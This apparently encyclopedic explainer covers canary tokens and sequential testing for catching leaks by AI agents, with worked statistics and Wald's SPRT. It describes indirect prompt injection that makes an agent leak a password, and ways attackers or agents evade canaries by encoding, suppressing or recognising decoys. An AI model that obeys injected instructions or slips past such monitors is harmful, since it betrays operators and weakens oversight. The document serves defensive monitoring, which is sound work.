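# Canary tokens and sequential testing for detecting leaks and misbehaviour by AI agents

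## What a canary is and what counts as catching a failure

A canary is an item that someone plants so that its appearance or mishandling signals a leak or other misbehaviour by an AI agent. It may be a fake password, a passage in a recognisable style, or a question whose answer the operator already knows. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, reading files and web pages, running programs and sending messages. Anyone who relies on canaries needs to know how likely a real failure is to trigger one and how many observations justify an alarm. A standard answer to the second question is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which adds up evidence after each observation and stops once there is enough to decide for or against an alarm.

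An agent that answers customers' questions may need a database password to do so. The password sits in the agent's context window, the text that the model reads before it writes anything, along with any web pages the agent fetches. Whoever writes one of those pages can hide an instruction in it, such as to append the password to the next reply, and a model that obeys leaks it. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) studies this attack, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. As a defence, the operator also puts a fake credential into the context. In the paper's prototype, the tool software fetches the real credentials from a separate map, so no legitimate call needs the fake one. A small program checks every reply for the fake credential. A match shows that something has gone wrong, without anyone having to interpret the reply.

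### Planted strings, semantic canaries and known-answer probes

The fake key is a planted string, also known as a honeytoken or canary token. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) use the term "lexical canary" for a distinctive sequence of tokens that can be recovered by exact or normalised matching, such as a random identifier, a filename or a reference code in a support message. Unlike the operator in the opening case, they use the string to identify the account behind a stranger's misbehaving agent. They plant it where the agent will read it, then ask the company that hosts the model to search its logs. In both settings, ordinary processing can alter the string and defeat exact matching, even when nobody is trying to hide anything. Speech recognition can get a code wrong, a browsing agent can summarise the page, and a long-running agent can replace old messages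 with shorter paraphrases.

A semantic canary survives such rewriting because it is a property of meaning, style, function or structure, which a classifier has to recognise. Chocron and colleagues give a caller's emotional state and a web page's layout as examples. Such properties are common. Many callers are angry, for example, so anger alone does not identify anyone. The researchers therefore draw a few properties in secret from a longer list and count a match only when enough of them appear together in one session.

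In a known-answer probe, the operator sets a small task and checks the result. *DataSentinel* (2025) uses one to screen text for injected instructions. The system instructs a detection model to repeat a secret key, a random seven-character string in the experiments, and to ignore the suspect text that follows. If the key is missing from the answer, the suspect text has probably diverted the model from its task, so the system flags that text as contaminated. Unlike a leaked database key, which raises the alarm when it appears, this key raises the alarm when it is missing. An operator can apply the same idea by slipping any question or task with a known correct result into an agent's work. Brady (2026) describes *Springdrift*, a runtime for agents that operate over weeks, whose input gate screens incoming prompts with "canary probes" and fixed text rules.

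Software engineers also use "canary" to mean a release canary, which is a new version of a program that a company gives to a few users first to see whether it fails. The evidence comes from those users' ordinary traffic, not from anything planted. A team that updates an agent may well run a release canary and a planted key at the same time, and their alarms mean quite different things.

### From bait files to language models

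Planting false items to expose a thief is older than computing. A honeytoken paper published by Symantec (2003) mentions map-makers who drew bogus roads to find out who was copying their maps. It also mentions Cliff Stoll, who left bait files for a German hacker and described the hunt in *The Cuckoo's Egg*. Decoy computers, or honeypots, go back to at least the 1980s, according to *SoK*, a survey of the field by Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025). The survey adds that people often call a decoy a "canary" when it is meant to shorten the time until someone notices a breach.

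The word "honeytoken" dates from February 2003. In *HoneyTokens*, Spitzner (2003) forwarded a message by Augusto Paes de Barros to a mailing list. De Barros asked why only machines should serve as bait when accounts and documents could too. The paper on Symantec's site followed in July with the example that became well known, in which a hospital adds a medical record for a "John F. Kennedy" who was never a patient. No staff member has a reason to open the record, so whoever does is most likely prying.

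Six years later, *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents*, by Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues, made the practice more systematic. It described a system that generated documents full of monitored fake logins, and it listed properties that a decoy should have. A decoy is "detectable" if an adversary who takes it triggers an alert with at least a stated probability, ideally 1. Decoys also had to leave legitimate users undisturbed. In the trial, 20 people accessed baited machines and 5 set off an alarm. That 25% is not a detection rate, because an unknown share of the 20 were just curious and never tried to use a stolen login.

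Juels and Rivest (2013), in *Honeywords*, applied the idea to stolen password files. Each account stores, say, 20 scrambled passwords, only one of which is real, and a separate hardened server stores only the position of the real one. A thief who unscrambles all 20 still has to guess which one is real. If the decoys are indistinguishable from the real password, that guess trips the alarm at least 95% of the time.

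Since late 2022, according to Bridges and colleagues, researchers have tried to use language models to make honeypots respond more like real machines. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) traces honeypots that target AI agents to late 2024, when Reworr and Volkov, and separately Pasquini and colleagues, hid instructions in decoy machines so that an attacking agent would reveal itself or sabotage its own work. Since then, defenders have also put canaries into the text that models process. In the largest case so far, reported in KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, the security firm Dragos says it sent out about two million prompts, each with its own fake secrets, and that attackers used secrets from prompts at three providers.

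### Hits, error rates and delay

In the fake database key example, suppose the program scans each reply the agent writes. Each reply is then one observation. Other set-ups score a whole turn or a whole session, so what the figures mean depends on the unit. A hit is an observation on which the detector fires.

A healthy agent produces a hit with some probability p0 per observation. For a random string p0 is very small, which is why the vendor text in Help Net Security's *Product showcase* (2026) can claim a near-zero false-positive rate. But p0 may not be zero, because a developer may ask the agent to print its whole configuration, including the fake key. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*, a practical guide, warns that planted web links cause the most false alarms of any bait, because people click on them and automated build systems and indexers fetch any link they find.

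When the agent is leaking or otherwise misbehaving, the probability of a hit per observation is p1. This can fall a long way short of 1. The injected instruction may work only now and then. The agent may give up the real key and leave the fake one alone, or it may encode the fake one so that the string no longer matches. And if p1 equals p0, the number of hits carries no information about that failure, however long the operator watches. (Were p1 lower than p0, an unusual lack of hits would itself point to the failure, but a rule that waits for hits would not pick it up.)

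Alpha and beta describe a whole test, meaning a rule that sets how many replies to scan and how many hits justify an alarm. Alpha is the probability that the test raises an alarm on a healthy agent, and beta is the probability that it clears a faulty one. Detection power is the probability that the test raises an alarm on a real failure within a stated number of observations, so it equals 1 − beta for a test that ends at that number. Detection delay is the number of observations, or the amount of time, from the start of the failure (here, when the agent begins to obey the poisoned page) to the alarm.

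The per-observation rates and the error rates of the test are easy to mix up and can differ enormously. Suppose, with invented figures, that p0 is 0.1%, p1 is 5%, and replies are independent of each other. On any single reply this canary misses a leaking agent 95 times in 100, which sounds useless. The outcome depends on the rule built on top of it:

| Alarm rule | Alpha (alarm on a healthy agent) | Beta (faulty agent cleared) |
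|---|---|---|
| First hit within 60 replies | 5.8% | 4.6% |
| Second hit within 60 replies | 0.2% | 19% |
| First hit within 1,000 replies | 63% | practically 0% |

So a detector that misses 95% of single replies can support a test that misses fewer than 5% of faulty agents. The last row shows the opposite mistake, which is to assume that a low false-alarm rate per reply stays low over a long run. At a rate of one in a thousand, a monitor that checks a thousand replies will more likely than not raise an alarm on an agent that has done nothing wrong. Waiting for a second hit nearly eliminates false alarms in the 60-reply test, but it misses more failures and takes longer, since a leaking agent produces its first hit after 20 replies on average and its second after 40. These figures assume that replies are independent. If one poisoned page produces a burst of 60 near-identical replies, they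 provide much less evidence than 60 independent ones.

The notation in the literature makes this confusion easy. Chauhan and Revankar also write α and β, but they use them for error rates of the text detector, not of a monitoring campaign. Their α is the detector's false-positive rate on benign outputs, which makes it a p0. Their β is the chance that the detector misses a honeytoken that has already leaked. p1 depends on β, but also on whether the agent leaks anything and whether what it leaks is the fake.

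Juels and Rivest argue that even a 25% chance of detection per guess would be enough to expose a thief who systematically exploits a stolen password file. At that rate, ten independent guesses, each at a different account, have about a 94% chance of raising at least one alarm.

### Seconds and observations

A claim that a canary works "in real time" usually refers to the speed of the detector. Chauhan and Revankar found that text matching added 2 milliseconds to a reply, but the wait for a match, or for enough matches, can be many orders of magnitude longer. They also built a monitor that keeps a running score of how much secret information a conversation has given away, and tested it on 50 synthetic 20-turn conversations in which the secret leaked in small portions. It caught 90% of them, typically at turn 9. A faster processor would not have caught any of the missed conversations, most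 of which had their attacks early and ended before the score reached the threshold.

The time an agent takes to produce nine turns or 20 replies depends on its traffic. An agent that writes 10,000 replies a day produces 20 in about three minutes, while one that files a single report each morning takes almost three weeks. The damage done before the alarm may therefore differ, even though the detector and the statistics are the same.

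Measuring delay only in observations can also mislead. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports on 59 runs of an AI attack framework in a cloud environment with planted decoys. Tracebit sells such canaries and ran the test itself. Every run touched a canary, most within five minutes. That is the shortest possible delay when measured in runs, but five minutes is a long time for an automated intruder. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes thieves who tried out stolen cloud credentials within ten seconds of taking them. A canary credential triggers an alert when someone uses it, not when someone steals it, so the delay includes the time the thief waits, which was at most ten seconds here but could be months.

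### What silence and a hit leave open

A canary that has not fired is weak evidence of safety unless one knows how likely it was to fire. Chocron and colleagues point out that a canary outside the agent's path provides no evidence, because the agent never reads it. Chauhan and Revankar's text detector scans the agent's prose but ignores the structured arguments that the agent passes to its tools, where many agents handle credentials. This gap matters more in practice. Chauhan and Revankar call it severe and recommend that operators apply the same checks to tool calls before the calls go out.

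A fake credential can also disappear when someone reinstalls a laptop or tidies a folder. According to Help Net Security's text, a decoy that disappears unnoticed is worse than none, because the team still believes it is covered. The claim comes from a vendor that sells automatic replacement, but it holds regardless, because p1 has dropped to zero and the dashboard may look the same.

Some attackers look out for decoys. Weinberg (2026) argues in *PHANTOM* that credentials made from a template are recognisable because they don't follow the naming habits of the organisation around them. *Say Shibboleth* cites an AI penetration tester that recognised open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt listed the telltale signs, and in 19% without the list. Those honeypots were decoy machines, and a random string in a context window offers far fewer clues. Still, we can't use a p1 measured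 on naive attackers to predict what an informed one will do.

A hit establishes that someone or something touched the bait, but not why. As the Symantec paper noted in 2003, an employee who opens a decoy file may be a spy or may be lost, and it takes other tools to find out which. A hit also may not reveal who was responsible. The alarms set off by the operator whom hrbrmstr tracked were genuine, but the addresses in them led to rented Google Cloud machines. Over six days, the operator took 53 canary credentials using a rotating set of these machines and forged names, including those of several AI companies' web crawlers. In one case, the machine that tried to use a stolen credential had never contacted the decoys.

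People can detect what an AI agent did without knowing whose agent it was, even when nobody is hiding. Chocron and colleagues give the example of the 2026 intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalous activity in an evaluation it was running. It became clear whose agents were responsible only when the two investigations converged.

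## How likely a canary is to fire

A failing agent produces a hit on a given observation only if three things happen. The failure has to touch the canary, meaning that the agent or its attacker takes the fake key and not just a real one. The canary has to survive whatever processing lies between that moment and the point where the detector looks. Then the detector has to recognise it. So

p1 = P(touch) × P(survival, given touch) × P(recognition, given survival).

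Each factor is conditional on the one before it, so the product is exact without assuming independence. A faulty agent can also set off the detector by accident, as a healthy one can, but that adds at most about p0. If touch is 50%, survival 60% and recognition 99%, p1 is about 30%. A perfect detector would raise p1 by less than half a percentage point, whereas raising survival to 90% would add about 15 points.

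### Touch, survival and recognition

Whether an agent triggers a canary depends heavily on where the canary is placed. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, let small language models attack a mock records service. At first the service leaked its real key through a debug page, and the decoys, such as a backup file containing a canary key, were elsewhere on the site. In both sessions with decoys, the model read the real key, exported the records in six calls and never requested a decoy. Ghifiardi then replaced the leaked key with a canary key, and a different model used it in 19 of 20 sessions. The second model also received instructions on where to look, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, an agent that already has a working key has little reason to look for another.

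In the remaining session, the model read the bait and then presented a credential that the service did not recognise, and no alarm followed.

Chocron and colleagues measured "reach", the share of planted strings that survive to the model's input. Rule-based text extraction kept nearly all the visible strings they plot. When a language model extracted the text, reach fell but stayed above 60% for each of these strings, though they plot only the top eight of 30. In a separate test with hacking agents, strings in file names and visible text survived better than strings in metadata and hidden form fields. An operator who scans the agent's output also needs the agent to include the string in what it writes.

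An exact string is usually easy to recognise if it arrives intact. Chauhan and Revankar report that their detector caught 99% of single leaked honeytokens in a small set of scenarios.

### One leaked credential among several

Chauhan and Revankar also give a formula for the case in which an attacker extracts one credential from the agent's context. Suppose the context holds r real credentials and k canaries, and the attacker cannot tell them apart. Each of the r + k strings is then equally likely to be the one that leaks, so the probability of touching a canary is k/(r + k). Let the miss rate be the share of leaked canaries that the detector fails to flag, for whatever reason, so that it covers both survival and recognition. The probability of a hit per leak is

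p1 = k/(r + k) × (1 − miss rate).

(Their paper writes m for the number of real credentials. Here m is kept for a number of hits.)

Adding canaries to the context makes it more likely that a leaked string is a canary, but it doesn't make the detector better at recognising one. If a single canary leaks, a detector with a 10% miss rate will miss it 10% of the time, however many other canaries are in the context. Chauhan and Revankar therefore warn against assuming that a detector with four canaries fails only once in 10,000 times, which is the chance of missing all four. That figure would be right if an attacker dumped the whole context at once and the detector's misses were independent of each other.

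With four real credentials and a 10% miss rate, the formula gives:

| Canaries (k) | Chance of touching a canary | Hit per leak (p1) | Leaks needed for 95% power | Average leaks of real credentials before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.18 | 16 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.45 | 6 | 1.1 |
| 16 | 80% | 0.72 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 36 | 90% | 0.81 | 2 | 0.1 |

Each observation here is one leak, and we assume in the power column that leaks are independent, so the probability of at least one hit in n leaks is 1 − (1 − p1)^n. This reaches 95% at n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p1), which is 15.1 for one canary and 5.01 for four, so we round up to 16 and 6. If the agent leaks something in one reply out of ten, 16 leaks take about 160 replies.

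The last column, r / (k × (1 − miss rate)), is the average number of times a thief takes a real key before a canary fires. An operator may care about this more than about power. A single canary among four real keys will probably catch a persistent thief eventually, but on average the thief takes real keys more than four times first (possibly the same one twice). Four canaries reduce that to about one. Adding more helps less and less, and the miss rate keeps p1 at or below 0.9. Extra canaries also give a healthy agent more fake keys to pick up by mistake, so they may cause more false alarms.

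### Attackers who can tell, and leaks that repeat

The factor k/(r + k) applies only if the attacker chooses blindly. Chauhan and Revankar say it can collapse if the context contains functional cues, meaning anything that ties a particular visible credential to a working tool. An example is a key next to the address of the company's actual database.

Suppose the attacker is w times as likely to take any given real credential as any given canary. With r real credentials and k canaries, the chance of touching a canary becomes k/(wr + k). With four of each, raising w from 1 to 10 lowers that chance from 50% to 9% and raises the number of leaks needed for 95% power from 6 to 36. If the attacker can always tell canaries from real credentials, the chance is zero however many leaks occur.

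Researchers have studied this problem for longer with honeywords, the decoy passwords proposed by Juels and Rivest. The "flatness" of a honeyword scheme is the best attacker's chance of picking the real password at the first attempt. *A New Storage Optimized Honeyword Generation Approach for Enhancing Security and Usability* (2015) points out that an attacker can recognise a real password if it resembles its owner's username. *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy* (2023) considers an attacker who first tries the "easy" accounts, where one of the stored candidates matches a password already exposed elsewhere. *An Information-theoretic Security Analysis of Honeyword* (2023) calculates flatness against an attacker who knows exactly how people choose passwords and how the system generates decoys. That is a sensible standard for fake API keys too, because testing them only on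 an attacker who picks at random assumes that attackers can't tell them from real ones.

An AI agent that recognises a decoy may not avoid it. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites work in which agents kept acting on traps they said they had recognised. *Say Shibboleth*, however, mentions attack agents whose designers let them skip any machine they suspect of being a honeypot. So w has to be measured for the kind of attacker one expects.

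Detection can also fail because leaks are not independent. If a poisoned page always causes the agent to leak the first key in its context, the probability that a canary fires is the same after 16 leaks as after one, which is 18% with a single canary in a random position.

The miss rate can hide the same problem. A 10% miss rate might mean that the detector misses each leaked canary with probability 10%, or that one attacker in ten encodes everything they take, so the detector never recognises it. Both give p1 = 0.45 for four canaries among four real keys. In the first case, six leaks are enough for 95% power. In the second, power levels off at 90% however many leaks there are. Because the average p1 is the same in both cases, a test needs to include several different attacks and report results for each.

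### Chance matches and legitimate contact

An exact match on a random string can happen by coincidence, but a longer string easily makes this less likely. Eight hexadecimal characters give 16^8, or about 4.3 billion, possible values. Runs of eight hexadecimal characters almost never appear in ordinary prose, but they do appear in software logs. A SHA-256 hash, a common kind of file fingerprint, is 64 hexadecimal characters long and contains 57 overlapping runs of eight. A fleet of agents that printed a million different hashes a day would match a given eight-character canary by accident about once every 75 days. With a 16-character canary, an accidental match would happen about once every billion years.

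Two prompts can also get the same short string by chance. If an operator gave each of two million prompts a random eight-character string, about 466 pairs of prompts would share one. Dragos reported canary prompts on roughly that scale. An alarm on a shared string would be genuine, but it wouldn't show which prompt had leaked.

Fuzzy matching, which accepts near misses, catches canaries that an agent has slightly garbled, but it also produces more accidental matches. For an eight-character hexadecimal string, 120 other strings differ in exactly one position and 6,300 differ in two. A detector that tolerates one changed character therefore accepts 121 strings instead of one, which raises the odds of a match at any position in random hexadecimal text from 1 in 4.3 billion to 1 in 35 million. Tolerating two changes raises them to 1 in 670,000. Longer strings can tolerate more changes before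 accidental matches become likely. In Chauhan and Revankar's comparison of text detectors, the false-positive rate was 8% for substring matching and 11% for fuzzy matching, which is too high to come from coincidences between random strings.

Most of p0 probably comes from legitimate contact. In one of Ghifiardi's multi-agent trials, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but still fetched the debug page, used the "leaked" canary key it found there instead of its own, and lost its access. In another trial, the legitimate agent saw the bait and left it alone. Two trials are too few to estimate a rate, but they undermine the old assumption that only intruders touch the bait. A longer random string would not have prevented the false alarm, because the match was accurate.

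### A worked match statistic: AgentFairBench

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) gives the full matching rule and error analysis for its canary. The benchmark tests whether AI agents treat people differently based on their names in hiring, lending and medical triage. Each item in its unpublished test set carries a 28-character token made up of the benchmark's name, the word "canary" and six random-looking characters. If a model reproduces the token, text from the benchmark has probably entered the model's training data or prompt.

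The detector first looks for an exact match, ignoring capital letters and extra spaces. If there is none, it slides a window of 28 characters along the text and compares each window with the token. The measure is

similarity = 1 − (edit distance) / (length of the longer string),

where the edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into the other. The detector keeps the highest similarity over all windows and flags the submission if it reaches 0.85. Four edits in 28 characters give 0.857 and five give 0.821, so the rule tolerates four.

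To measure false positives, Morla and colleagues ran the detector on 528 pieces of model-written text, about 68,000 characters, from prompts without the token. It flagged none, and the highest similarity was 0.308. They also calculate that if text were uniformly random over the token's 16 different symbols, the whole token would appear at a given position with probability 16^−28, or about 2 in 10^34. They add that the measured rate is the one to trust, and they are right, because real text is not uniformly random. Twenty-two of the token's 28 characters are a name, an ordinary word and two hyphens, which anyone writing about the benchmark's canary might type.

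The fuzzy stage can flag a model that knows the pattern but invents the last six characters. The first 22 already match, and the rule allows four errors, so only two of the six need to be correct. If the ending is random hexadecimal, that happens at least 5% of the time. The clean texts in the control set evidently contained no invented tokens of this kind, so a test on them could not reveal the problem. A token with 28 random characters would avoid it, as would a rule requiring an exact match on the random part.

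A flag also does not establish its cause, since someone may have pasted the repository into a prompt. The absence of a flag is even weaker evidence, because a model can learn the benchmark from a paraphrase that omits the token. Morla and colleagues call the canary a tripwire, not a contamination test. Their error analysis covers false positives and chance matches but not false negatives.

### Requiring m hits among k canaries

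For semantic canaries, Chocron and colleagues declare a match when the classifier finds at least m of the k properties planted in a session. If each planted property is detected independently with probability d, the number found follows a binomial distribution. There are C(k, i) ways to choose which i of the k are found, and each of them has probability d^i × (1 − d)^(k − i). Adding up the cases from m to k gives

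P(match) = Σ C(k, i) × d^i × (1 − d)^(k − i), for i = m, …, k.

The same formula gives the false-match rate once d is replaced by b, the chance that the classifier finds a given property in an unmarked session. Take k = 5, d = 90% and b = 10% (invented figures):

| Properties required (m) | Match on a marked session | Match on an unmarked session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 41% |
| 2 | 99.95% | 8.1% |
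| 3 | 99.1% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 0.001% |

Requiring three properties instead of one lowers the detection rate by less than one percentage point and cuts false matches by a factor of nearly 50. For most purposes, the further drop in false matches from requiring five doesn't justify the further loss of detection.

The figures for unmarked sessions are probably too optimistic, because properties tend to occur together. In Chocron and colleagues' experiments with hacking agents, an unmarked session set off 6.3 of 28 property detectors on average, which makes b about 22%. If properties occurred independently, at least four of five would match by accident in about 1% of unmarked sessions, but the measured rate was 3.6%. Such a gap would be expected if some sessions have many properties at once, though part of it could be chance, since there were only 150 unmarked sessions.

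A higher m also makes evasion easier, because an attacker can avoid a match by suppressing k − m + 1 of the planted properties. For k = 5, that means three properties when m = 3 but only one when m = 5. But the attacker doesn't know which five were planted. If they were drawn secretly from a list of 30 and m = 3, the attacker would have to suppress 28 of the 30 to be certain of avoiding a match.

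The rule assumes that all k canaries reach the detector together, as the properties of a single conversation do. It works poorly for stolen credentials. An attacker who takes one key can trigger at most one canary, so a rule that requires hits on two different canaries cannot detect the theft until a second one leaks.

### Testing a canary before relying on it

To get numbers for the formulas, testers have to cause failures on purpose. Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) give a good template in *ContextLeak*. They test methods meant to stop a model from revealing private examples in its prompt. In each run, a coin flip decides whether a canary replaces one of the examples. An auditor sees only the output and has to say whether the canary was there. The runs with a canary give a true-positive rate, and those without give a false-positive rate. To compare attacks, they ran 100 trials of each.

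For a fake credential, the canary should stay in the context on every run, and the coin flip should decide whether the web page the agent reads contains a working injection. The hit rate estimates p1 on runs with the injection and p0 on runs without it. The estimate of p1 also depends on which injections are used. Choi and colleagues search for the queries that extract the most, because they want to know the worst possible leakage. An operator who tested only with such queries would probably overestimate p1 for clumsier or more selective attacks.

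The clean runs should differ from the poisoned ones only in lacking the failure. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that their marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones and that they ran no length-matched controls. Some of the measured detection may therefore come from the classifier having more text to work with.

Small tests leave wide margins of error. Ghifiardi's 19 hits in 20 sessions give a rate of 95%, but the 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, runs from 76% to 99%. If a test of the four-canary set-up produced 9 hits in 20 leaks, the interval for p1 would be 26% to 66%, and reaching 95% power could take anywhere from 3 to 11 leaks. With 45 hits in 100 leaks, it would take between 4 and 7.

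The textbook confidence interval, which assumes that the error follows a bell curve, fails badly here. After 0 hits in 20 trials it has zero width, which wrongly implies that hits are impossible. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests of language models. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tested nominal 95% intervals for yes-or-no scores. With 15 data points, intervals from the bootstrap method, which resamples the data, contained the true value 69% of the time, compared with 96% for Wilson intervals.

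When a test produces no hits in n independent trials, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the true rate, with 95% confidence. *Missing data as data* attributes the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If the true rate is p, the chance of no hits is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small, since −ln 0.05 is 2.996. For 99% confidence the numerator is 4.6. AgentFairBench had 0 flags in 528 texts, so the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 0.57%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which discusses the rule for side effects of drugs, warns that it can make an event nobody has observed look more frequent than it is.

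For 20 trials, the rule gives an upper limit of 15%. The Wilson interval, which allows for error on both sides, gives 16.1%. So although none of Ghifiardi's 20 attacks on the repaired service exported the records, the data were still compatible with a success rate of up to 16%.

The rule also applies to misses. A detector that catches all of 60 planted leaks has a miss rate below about 5%, and supporting a claim of less than 1% requires catching all of 300. Those 300 should be different leaks, because running the same poisoned page 300 times mostly measures how well the detector handles that page.

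False-alarm rates take much more data to establish. To show that p0 is below 0.1%, an operator needs 3,000 clean replies without a hit. Suppose the agent writes 10,000 replies a day and the team will accept one false alarm a month. Then p0 must be below 1 in 300,000, and showing this takes 900,000 replies without a hit, or 90 days of traffic from an agent known to be healthy. In general, the test has to run without a hit for three times as long as the interval between false alarms that the team wants to guarantee.

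## The sequential probability ratio test, step by step

Once p0 and p1 are set, an operator has to decide how many observations to take. A fixed-length test takes the same number regardless of the results, even if the agent leaks in each of its first ten replies. In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Wald (1945) proposed the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), whose length depends on the data.

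The test compares two simple hypotheses, meaning that each one fixes the probability of every outcome. For a canary, the hypotheses are that the hit rate is exactly p0 (the agent is healthy) and that it is exactly p1 (the agent is faulty). The test also assumes that observations are independent and that the hit rate stays the same throughout.

A hit is p1/p0 times as probable on a faulty agent as on a healthy one. A clean observation is (1 − p1)/(1 − p0) times as probable, which is slightly less than 1. Multiplying these factors together gives the likelihood ratio of the whole record. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so after h hits and c clean observations the log-likelihood ratio is

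total = h × ln(p1/p0) + c × ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)).

Each hit adds a fixed amount to a running total, and each clean observation subtracts a fixed amount. The test raises an alarm when the total reaches an upper threshold, clears the agent when it falls to a lower one, and otherwise takes another observation.

### Where the thresholds come from

Let B be the likelihood ratio at which the test raises an alarm and A the ratio at which it clears the agent, with A below 1 and B above it. Consider all the records that end in an alarm. Each of them is at least B times as probable on a faulty agent as on a healthy one. If we add up their probabilities, the total for a faulty agent is 1 − beta and the total for a healthy agent is alpha, so

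1 − beta ≥ B × alpha.

The same argument for the records that end in clearance gives beta ≤ A × (1 − alpha). If the ratio always landed exactly on a threshold when the test stopped, both would be equalities, and solving them gives Wald's thresholds:

upper: ln B = ln((1 − beta)/alpha)

lower: ln A = ln(beta/(1 − alpha)).

The derivation doesn't use the distribution of the data, so an operator can set the thresholds from the desired error rates alone.

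In practice the ratio usually jumps past a threshold instead of landing on it, so the thresholds achieve the target error rates only approximately. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) gives the limits that still hold. The true alpha is at most alpha/(1 − beta), the true beta is at most beta/(1 − alpha), and the two true rates add up to no more than the target alpha + beta. With targets of 1% for alpha and 5% for beta, the individual limits are 1.05% and 5.05%. An operator who needs a strict guarantee on both targets can use B = 1/alpha and A = beta instead.

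### A worked example

Suppose a canary fires on 1% of a healthy agent's replies and 10% of a faulty agent's, and the operator wants alpha = 1% and beta = 5%. So p0 = 0.01 and p1 = 0.10, and one reply is one observation. Then

- a hit adds ln(0.10/0.01) = 2.303
- a clean reply subtracts 0.095, since ln(0.90/0.99) = −0.095
- the alarm threshold is ln(0.95/0.01) = 4.554
- the clearance threshold is ln(0.05/0.99) = −2.986.

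Here is a short record in which the 5th, 14th and 23rd replies are hits:

| Replies | Result | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 4 clean | −0.381 | −0.381 |
| 5 | hit | +2.303 | 1.921 |
| 6–13 | 8 clean | −0.762 | 1.159 |
| 14 | hit | +2.303 | 3.461 |
| 15–22 | 8 clean | −0.762 | 2.699 |
| 23 | hit | +2.303 | 5.002 |

The total passes the threshold of 4.554 at the 23rd reply, and the test raises an alarm. The record is then about 149 times as probable from a faulty agent as from a healthy one. If the third hit had come at reply 30, the total would have been 4.334, and the test would have continued.

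Because each kind of reply always changes the total by the same amount, the operator can work out all the stopping points in advance:

| Hits so far | Alarm if the latest hit came by reply | Clear the agent at reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 32 |
| 1 | – | 57 |
| 2 | 2 | 82 |
| 3 | 27 | 107 |
| 4 | 52 | 132 |
| 5 | 78 | 158 |

A monitor using this table needs only two counters and no logarithms. Two hits trigger an alarm only if they are the first two replies, because two hits and one clean reply total 4.510, just short of the threshold. Most alarms therefore need at least three hits.

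The stricter thresholds, 1/alpha and beta, make almost no difference here. They change nothing until an agent has at least four hits. The deadline for the fifth hit then moves from reply 78 to reply 77, and clearance with four hits moves from reply 132 to reply 133. Since these thresholds guarantee limits on both error rates, there is little reason not to use them.

### How long the test takes on average

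The average length of the test follows from Wald's identity, which *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, proves in a few lines. The average total at the moment of stopping equals the average number of observations times the average change per observation. This holds even though the stopping point depends on the data, because the decision to take each observation comes before its value is known and so can't favour high or low values.

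For a faulty agent, the total changes by an average of 0.10 × 2.303 − 0.90 × 0.0953 = 0.1445 per reply. If we ignore the jump past the threshold, the final total is 4.554 with probability 95% and −2.986 with probability 5%, so its average is 4.177. The test therefore takes an average of 4.177/0.1445, or about 29, replies.

On a healthy agent, the average change per reply is 0.01 × 2.303 − 0.99 × 0.0953 = −0.0713, and the average final total is 0.01 × 4.554 − 0.99 × 2.986 = −2.910. Dividing the average final total by the average change gives about 41 replies. Clearing a healthy agent takes longer than catching a faulty one, even though the clearance threshold is closer to zero, because each clean reply is weak evidence.

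The shortest fixed-length test that meets the same targets takes 76 replies and raises an alarm if at least four are hits. Its actual error rates are 0.7% and 4.7%. In practice, an operator would stop as soon as the outcome was certain, so the test would take about 39 replies on a faulty agent and 74 on a healthy one. Compared with this, the SPRT saves some time in catching faulty agents and much more in clearing healthy ones. The saving on healthy agents may matter more to an operator who pays for each test, for example by running known-answer probes, because most agents are presumably healthy.

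The figures of 29 and 41 are also lower limits. Wald showed that no test with these error rates can have a lower average under either hypothesis, as Xing and Fellouris (2026) explain in *Active Sequential Signal Detection with Asynchronous Decisions*. An SPRT reaches both limits exactly if it never jumps past a threshold.

### The optimality theorem

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved a stronger result, which Wald had earlier conjectured. No other test of the same two simple hypotheses, with alpha and beta no higher than the SPRT's, needs fewer observations on average, whether the agent is healthy or faulty. The result, as usually stated, requires independent observations from a single distribution and thresholds on either side of a likelihood ratio of 1.

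The MIT notes call this result unexpectedly strong. At the same error rates, no test can catch faulty agents sooner than the SPRT, even by taking longer over healthy ones.

If each observation carries a fixed penalty and each wrong decision a larger one, the best thresholds are constant. Penalties already incurred can't be changed, so only future ones matter. Since observations are independent, the past affects the decision only through the likelihood ratio, and the best decision at a given ratio is the same at reply 10 as at reply 1,000. In *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio*, Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma (2025) use this kind of argument in an elementary proof for a coin biased by a known amount towards either heads or tails. They draw every possible count of heads and tails as a cell in a grid and colour each cell "heads", "tails" or "toss again".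 They then recolour an arbitrary rule bit by bit until only two parallel lines remain, and show that the combined penalty for errors and tosses never rises, apart from an initial increase that can be made arbitrarily small.

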